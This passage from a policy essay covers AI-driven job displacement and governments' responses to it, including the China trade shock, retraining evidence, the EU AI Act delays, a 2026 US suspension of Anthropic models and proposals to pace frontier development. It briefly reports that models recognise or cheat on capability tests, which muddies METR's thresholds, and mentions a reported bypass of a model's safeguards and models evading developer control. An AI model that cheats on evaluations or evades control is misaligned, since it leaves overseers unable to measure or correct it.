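The best evidence on how quickly people move into other work comes from an earlier shock, competition from Chinese imports. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the United States into 722 commuting areas and compared those whose factories competed with Chinese imports to those whose factories did not. They found that the exposed areas lost more manufacturing jobs and had higher unemployment and lower wages. A later paper by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated that imports from China eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

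That is a small number for a country whose employers hire about five million people in an ordinary month. The imports also grew over a decade, which gave everyone time to anticipate them. In theory, the labour market should have been able to adjust.

Areas of the United States that were exposed to competition from Chinese imports recovered poorly. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson followed these areas to 2019, nine years after the growth in imports had levelled off. Manufacturing employment, total employment as a share of the population and income per person were all still lower in exposed areas. About 86% of the lost manufacturing jobs became a loss in overall employment, so other industries had made up for only about one in seven. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39. The damage was worst in areas with few graduates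 and a narrow range of industries.

*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) then tracked the areas and their inhabitants separately. After 2010 the number of jobs in exposed areas more than recovered, but the new jobs in hospitals, schools, shops and hotels went mostly to immigrants and to people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived. Former factory workers seldom moved into these jobs, and workers who had been there from the start never fully recovered their lost earnings.

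*Trade Adjustment* (2014), by the same three economists and Jae Song, tracked manufacturing workers from 1992 to 2007. Over that period, workers in industries heavily exposed to imports earned almost half a year's pay less than those in lightly exposed ones. High earners tended to change employers with little loss, while low earners often moved to another factory job where they were again exposed to imports.

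AI may be easier to adapt to than factory closures in some respects. Accountants and programmers live in most cities, whereas a furniture factory may have been a town's main employer. Many of the workers exposed to AI also have degrees. But a factory worker in 2005 could look for office work, while AI affects many kinds of office work at once. The closest parallel to a factory town may be a poorer country such as the Philippines, where outsourcing provides more than 8% of national income and about 70% of the work comes from North America.

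### What retraining achieves

Governments usually respond to displacement by offering retraining. The largest American trial of this approach began in 2011 and randomly assigned job seekers at 28 local employment agencies to different levels of help. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) found that support from staff, such as career counselling, raised earnings. Adding money for training did not raise earnings further within 30 months. But many people without that money found training elsewhere, so the trial tested the value of the funding more than that of the training.

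Programmes that prepare people for particular jobs have done better. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of courses designed around unfilled, well-paid jobs in industries such as IT and health care. Earnings rose by 12% to 34%. These programmes screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, and mostly served people on low wages, so a 50-year-old bookkeeper who has just lost a good salary might benefit less.

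Benjamin Hyman (2018) studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers displaced by imports. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, so acceptance depended partly on luck. Accepted workers earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than similar workers who were not accepted, though their annual earnings were no longer higher by the end of that period. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, when its authorisation lapsed, and it had never covered people displaced by software.

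Retraining can therefore help, but it takes time, and trainees have to pay their bills in the meantime.

### When firms automate too fast

*Inefficient Automation* (2025), by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, models displaced workers who take a long time to move into new occupations and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. In this model, firms automate faster than is best for society, even if reducing inequality is not a goal.

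A simplified case shows why. A worker earns $40,000 a year. Automation halves her income in the first year, while she looks for other work. In the second year she earns $61,000, because she has found a job in a more productive economy. At an interest rate of 5%, the $20,000 she loses is worth as much as the $21,000 she later gains. If she could borrow freely, she could spend $40,000 in both years and be no worse off.

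But no bank will lend to her, so she has to live on $20,000. If halving her spending hurts as much as doubling it helps, she would need $80,000 in the second year to make up for the first, $19,000 more than she gets. The firm weighs present costs against future profits at the market interest rate and doesn't count her bad year. When thousands of firms make the same choice, they displace many workers early in the transition, when those workers are least able to bear the loss of income.

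A government could reduce this harm by taxing automation temporarily, so that fewer people lose income at the same time and more have moved to other work before their old jobs disappear. Once workers have moved, the tax is no longer needed. Beraja and Zorzi fitted a version of the model to the American economy and found that the best speed of automation is considerably slower than the one firms choose. Slowing automation raised welfare by about 4% in the model, and the gains were still important when the government also provided generous social insurance.

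Many of the people most exposed to AI could not afford a long job search. In French business administration, clerks earn an average of €13.1 an hour after deductions and have an exposure score of 96, while managers earn €29.7 and score 73. Manning and Aguirre (2026), cited by Brookings, estimated that about 6 million Americans are both highly exposed and badly placed to adapt if AI took their jobs, because of small savings, age, narrow skills or few local jobs, and that most of them are women.

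The main objection to a slowdown is that it also delays the benefits. If a technology would permanently raise output by 5%, each year of delay costs 5% of a year's output, and some of that loss falls on patients and customers who are poorer than the workers the delay protects. It might be cheaper to address the borrowing problem directly. In the simplified case, a public loan of $20,000, repaid with $21,000 a year later, would leave the worker with $40,000 in both years without delaying the technology, and a transfer would help her even more.

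Beraja and Zorzi assume that governments lack the means to do this fully. That is realistic, since officials would have to work out who lost income because of AI, and economists studying the question disagree even about whole occupations. A tax on automation has the same difficulty, because someone must decide which software replaces workers and which helps them. The 4% estimate comes from a model of earlier automation. AI could displace people faster, which would strengthen the case for slowing down, or produce new medicines sooner, which would weaken it. Where a government can pay displaced workers quickly and for long enough, it should probably do that first, then slow automation to reduce whatever harm remains.

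### Whether gradual change is protecting workers

So far, gradual change has protected most people who already have jobs, but it has done much less for people looking for their first one. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) notes that American unemployment was still below 5% in May 2026. Even the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI had more workers in June 2026 than when ChatGPT appeared.

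Starting work in a weak job market lowers earnings for years, though usually not for life. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first and took around ten years to catch up. They recovered partly by moving to better employers once hiring picked up. If AI keeps entry-level hiring permanently low, today's graduates may not be able to recover this way.

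The protection for existing workers also has a limit. If 15% of an employer's staff leave each year, it can shrink by up to 15% a year without dismissing anyone. If people become 23% less likely to leave, as young French workers have, the limit drops to about 11.5%. Slow hiring therefore reduces the number of jobs employers can cut without dismissals, just as they may need to cut more.

These measures would show whether the protection is failing:

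| Measure | Evidence so far | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Job separations in exposed occupations | Falling in the United States and France | They rise there while staying steady elsewhere |
| Employment of experienced workers | No gap like the one among the young | A gap opens for people over 35 |
| Total employment of Americans aged 22–25 | Down about 2% since November 2022 | Other jobs stop making up for the losses in exposed ones |
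| Employment at firms that use AI intensively | No significant fall in France | It falls as more firms become intensive users |
| What displaced workers do next | In middle-income countries, half of those leaving call centres find similar office or sales work, usually for less pay | Longer periods without work and larger pay cuts |

One of these signs may already have appeared in California. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates there among graduates in exposed jobs. California could be an exception, especially since it has so many technology companies.

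Payroll companies can report job losses within weeks, but it takes much longer to learn whether people recovered from them. The main American survey of displaced workers runs every two years. If AI began to cause lasting losses of income just after one survey, researchers would not see them in the next one for almost two years, and many of the workers would have spent their savings by then.

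## Ways for governments and companies to gain time

If a government waits for good data on displaced workers, it will help many of them too late, but if it acts sooner, it may tax the wrong software. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do.

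Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" over AI. Systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly. Officials may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Collingridge's problem comes largely from the interests that build up around a technology, but the evidence dilemma would remain even if AI companies did whatever regulators asked, because people might be harmed while regulators were still gathering data.

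Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much and advised people to prefer technologies they can still correct after discovering a mistake. By that standard, a closed model is a safer choice than an open-weight model, because its developer can withdraw it quickly, while nobody can recall open weights after release.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, concludes that governments have often escaped the dilemma. This was easiest when the danger worked in a familiar way. Regulators can predict what a new factory's smoke will do to people's lungs without fully understanding the factory. Governments also succeeded with some complex, dangerous systems, such as nuclear power and airliners, because a limited number of experts operated them and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Even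 the Chernobyl accident did less damage than American coal power stations. It killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards and may kill about 4,000 more through cancer, while pollution from the coal stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

Governments have been less successful at regulating a technology when the harm depended on how people responded to it, or when its uses were broad and hard to define. AI has both problems. But training the largest models looks more like nuclear power, since only a few companies can do it, so governments should find it easier to control how companies build the most advanced models than what millions of people do with them. The article also warns that in many of its success stories regulators acted after the damage had begun, which works only if the damage is gradual and reversible.

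### The EU AI Act

The European Union tried to act early. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The dates below come from the Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) and *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | |
| Parliament and governments agree on it | December 2023 | 2 years 8 months |
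| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 4 months |
| First bans apply, such as on social scoring | February 2025 | 3 years 10 months |
| Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4 years 4 months |
| Authorities can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| Rules begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
| Rules begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 | 7 years 4 months |

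The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so negotiators had to add them. The Commission acted before it knew what it most needed to regulate, much as Collingridge would have expected.

The high-risk rules cover uses such as recruitment software, and companies were supposed to follow them from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 29 June 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the delay took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. European institutions needed eight months to turn the delay into law, a fifth of the 40 months they had needed for the Act itself.

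The Commission had a respectable reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. Enforcing the rules without them might have meant acting before anyone knew what to require. But job applicants rejected by biased software must now wait until December 2027 for protection that the Commission proposed in April 2021. Companies that prepared on time have also learned that deadlines can be postponed.

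The same law bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban began on 2 December 2026, about five months after the Council approved the law. The harm had identifiable victims, and almost nobody defended it.

### Nineteen days in June

The United States had no comparable law, but its government acted much faster. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

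An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump put off signing it because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Lawfare adds that the White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it began, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a similar pressure in fishing, where nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely take and politicians tend to respond to the uncertainty by allowing a larger catch.

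Ten days after signing the order, the administration abandoned the voluntary approach for one company. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its newly launched models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

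Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than a hundred security specialists made the same point in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the government had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate and had used export controls as a last resort.

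Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models four days later. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

The government moved this fast by giving up a fair and open process. It published neither the directive nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that it probably relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Officials had regularly used that power to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. Because of this secrecy, other developers could not check whether their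 own models had the same weakness. The ban also kept security specialists in allied countries from using the models for defence. And because the Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, many people suspected that the government was singling the company out.

A slower process, such as a month of public hearings, would have been reckless if the technique had given anyone access to the model's full hacking ability. But a government can act in an evening, publish its reasons within days and then let a judge review them. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, calls for compulsory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

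The administration has continued to act quickly and mostly in private. On 26 June OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and by 8 July officials had approved a broad release. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this a "shadow AI policy". A company that has seen the government shut down a competitor's product will probably feel obliged to comply with the next request.

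### Three bills and an 18-month wait

Congress could replace these private arrangements with public rules, but it has been slow. By August 2026, the only AI law the current Congress had passed made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes and similar images, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft covering topics from teacher training to the largest models. They split it up because a single bill might have gone to eight committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven of the pieces cleared one committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The House then broke for the midterm elections.

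*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals for frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the summer's draft would have suspended some of them for three years.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
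|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who examines the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, including before internal use |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

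Of the three drafts, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing AI that speeds up AI research. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or how much computing and other resources go into them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

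Its weakness is that most of its measures would start only 18 months after signing. If the president signed it at the end of June 2027, which would be quick, they would start at the end of December 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. Even if that AI arrives a year later than forecast, the measures meant to slow it down would start at about the same time.

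The Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost at once. For 18 months, the government could stop a company but might not yet have its own evaluators inside to judge when it should. This would resemble what happened in June, except that it would be lawful. A new regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, but Congress could shorten the gap by sending evaluators into the few largest companies first.

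### Waiting between one model and the next

Slowing development would lengthen warning time by delaying dangerous abilities. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Giving governments the means to slow down was a more modest request than the immediate six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had proposed in 2023, which no leading laboratory adopted.

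On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for a slower pace. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause. He also proposes that laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

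Whether 90 days is a long time depends on how fast companies would otherwise move. The table assumes that companies do no work on the next model during a three-month wait.

| Time to build the next model | With the wait | Development takes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 months | 1.25 times as long |
| 6 months | 9 months | 1.5 times as long |
| 3 months | 6 months | Twice as long |
| 1 month | 4 months | Four times as long |

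A fixed wait therefore slows progress only a little when progress is already slow, and most when AI has begun to speed up its own development. This is an advantage, because governments don't have to agree beforehand on whether an acceleration is coming. The real delay would be shorter than the table shows, since a company could use the time to build data centres or plan the next model with help from the old one.

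The wait would help only if people used it to learn something. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks (77 days), so a wait of 60 to 90 days is roughly long enough for one serious outside investigation, but far too short to pass a law or retrain anybody.

Competition is a harder problem. Open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. If American companies waited three months and nobody else did, one wait could use up most of that lead. Rivals would slow down somewhat too, since they learn from the leaders, but few governments would want to rely on that. This is why the employees asked for an international effort. An international agreement would need inspectors who could tell whether a company was secretly using its new model, because outsiders can't see such use.

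Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry bending regulation to serve itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Strict rules may protect a large company because it can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. Trump made nearly the opposite complaint in September, when he wrote that strong regulation would drive the AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

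CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only a federal judge could order the suspension.

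That bill would have protected Anthropic from a repeat of June. It would also have overridden certain state laws and let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood, but "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had done. It would still have required Anthropic to undergo outside evaluations and given evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The evidence suggests that Anthropic wants regulation but also wants to choose its terms, and legislators can take its warning seriously without accepting its draft.

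### Restriction or resilience

Once a new AI ability exists, restricting access to it delays its spread. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson wrote that AI looked like a normal technology in the economy so far, but he doubted that it would stay normal. He cited a prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60% chance that AI would be able to improve itself by 2028. Thompson contrasted this with cars, which changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses. If AI was abnormal in this way, he thought, governments might have to take the extraordinary step of stopping companies from selling products that were too dangerous.

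Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan answered him in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They call government action extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm occurs, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They do not rule out such action, but think each feature requires a stronger justification.

They wrote when the order of 2 June was only a rumour, and they considered voluntary testing a mild measure that might give defenders useful time. The directive of 12 June had all three features. The government acted because it feared harm, targeted a company that had attacked nobody, and did not ask Congress.

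Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to grow. Since rivals can match a leading model within months, a government that wants to keep an ability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models next, then perhaps require approval for every release or limit where researchers can work. They ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. They have some reason for concern, because the US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. This precedent shows that officials can misjudge a technology, but it doesn't make an engineered disease any less dangerous.

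Kapoor and Narayanan would put most effort into resilience, which shortens adaptation time. Governments could pay experts to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, and extend rewards for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products. They could also ask trusted specialists to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in screening. These measures would help whether an attacker used a leading American model, a downloaded copy or no AI at all.

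The weakness in their case, which they admit, is that American governments have neglected resilience. When they wrote, their best recent example of federal effort on cyber risk was a letter of recommendations from members of Congress. Their strategy for shortening adaptation time depends on slow institutions, so it may itself take too long, whereas Thompson's approach is quicker.

But a restriction does not repair anything. Project Glasswing gave defenders months of extra time, and the volunteers' backlog of unrepaired software still grew. If somebody then finds a much cheaper way to train models, the restricted ability will spread anyway, to a society that has relied on it staying scarce. A restriction can even slow adaptation if it takes the best tools away from defenders, as the June ban did.

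The disagreement between the two essays is narrower than it looks. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access might help in the short run, and on this point Thompson argues mainly against people who would restrict nothing. The two sides differ on how long a restriction should last and what would justify it. A government could make any restriction expire after a few months unless officials publicly renewed it, and fund the repairs that defenders are meant to make while it lasts. That would answer most of Kapoor and Narayanan's objections to open-ended control and still allow the quick action that Thompson thinks AI may require.

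### Deciding in advance

A company or government can also choose its response before it needs one. In an "if-then" commitment, it promises to take a specific action once a model has a particular ability. Stock exchanges' automatic trading pauses work in a similar way. Such a commitment removes most of the decision stage. In the hypothetical case of AI-assisted fraud, where society had 24 months of warning, a law already in place that took effect on agreed evidence would cut the response from 39 months to 27. Society would then be three months late instead of 15.

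AI companies have made many promises of this kind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep below those thresholds. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

Some of the promises have worked. Anthropic kept one when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out biological misuse. Several other developers also added safeguards in 2025 because of similar doubts. They acted before they had proof of danger, so they avoided one side of the evidence dilemma, the risk of acting too late. They gave up little, since they could still sell the models.

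Companies have made weaker promises where keeping them might mean falling behind competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its own policy and dropped its promise to hold back training unilaterally whenever its safeguards were not ready. Each company can reasonably say that stopping alone would achieve little, which is an argument for making the commitments binding on everyone. A few jurisdictions have started to do this. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Legislatures can also postpone legal deadlines, as the EU has done, but they have to do so in public.

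A commitment also needs a measurable threshold, which is hard to set when models recognise tests or cheat in them. METR's estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. A company that had promised to act at 40 hours could have argued that the model had crossed the threshold or that it hadn't. A better commitment would specify in advance what the company will do if a test doesn't give a reliable result. The company could treat the threshold as crossed until a sound test showed otherwise, which would give it a strong reason to fix the test.

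Publishing the threshold matters for the same reason. The American government has a classified threshold for models' hacking ability under the order of 2 June, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model has crossed it or whether officials did what they had planned.

### A sudden problem and a slow one

Suppose a company discovers during testing that its new model can break into most hospitals' computers. It keeps the model private, but expects equally capable models to be freely available in five months. Officials need one month to confirm the finding, four to agree on a response and seven to get hospitals to repair their systems.

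| Preparation before the discovery | Recognition | Decision | Implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| Officials have already chosen the response | 1 month | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| Hospitals can also install repairs automatically | 1 month | None | 3 months | 4 months |

The restriction on access gives hospitals five months of warning that they would not otherwise have. Neither the restriction nor the advance decision is enough by itself, because hospitals are ready in time only if somebody has also paid for better systems before the danger appeared. Gandhi and colleagues would count part of this as coping capacity, and a government cannot build much of that during an emergency.

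A 90-day wait at the leading company does little here unless its competitors also wait, because they are catching up with a model that already exists. The wait is more useful if the sudden danger is loss of control, which restricting access would not prevent. Making the company wait before it lets the model work on its successor gives evaluators a chance to find the problem first. They also need the company's agreement to stop if they find it.

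The hypothetical country where taxes on wages supply 60% of government revenue, and that share falls by two percentage points a year, has a slow problem. Restricting access to AI would not help, because the harm comes from ordinary companies using it lawfully. Slower development would help a little. If everything took 1.25 times as long, the share would take 31 years to fall to 10% instead of 25. But the country already has enough time to act, and six more years would not help much if the decline remained too gradual for anyone to feel obliged to use them.

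Resilience suits this problem better, since there is ample time to strengthen voting rights, spread the ownership of AI companies or find taxes that keep the government dependent on its citizens. Without a clear warning, it is hard to get anyone to start, but an advance commitment could help. Parliament could pass a law now that requires new limits on automating government and new protections for citizens' influence once wages supply less than half of revenue. The country would reach that point after five years, while a general strike could still hurt the government. A later parliament might postpone the law, as European legislators postponed theirs, so its supporters would do well to put it in the constitution while most voters still have jobs.
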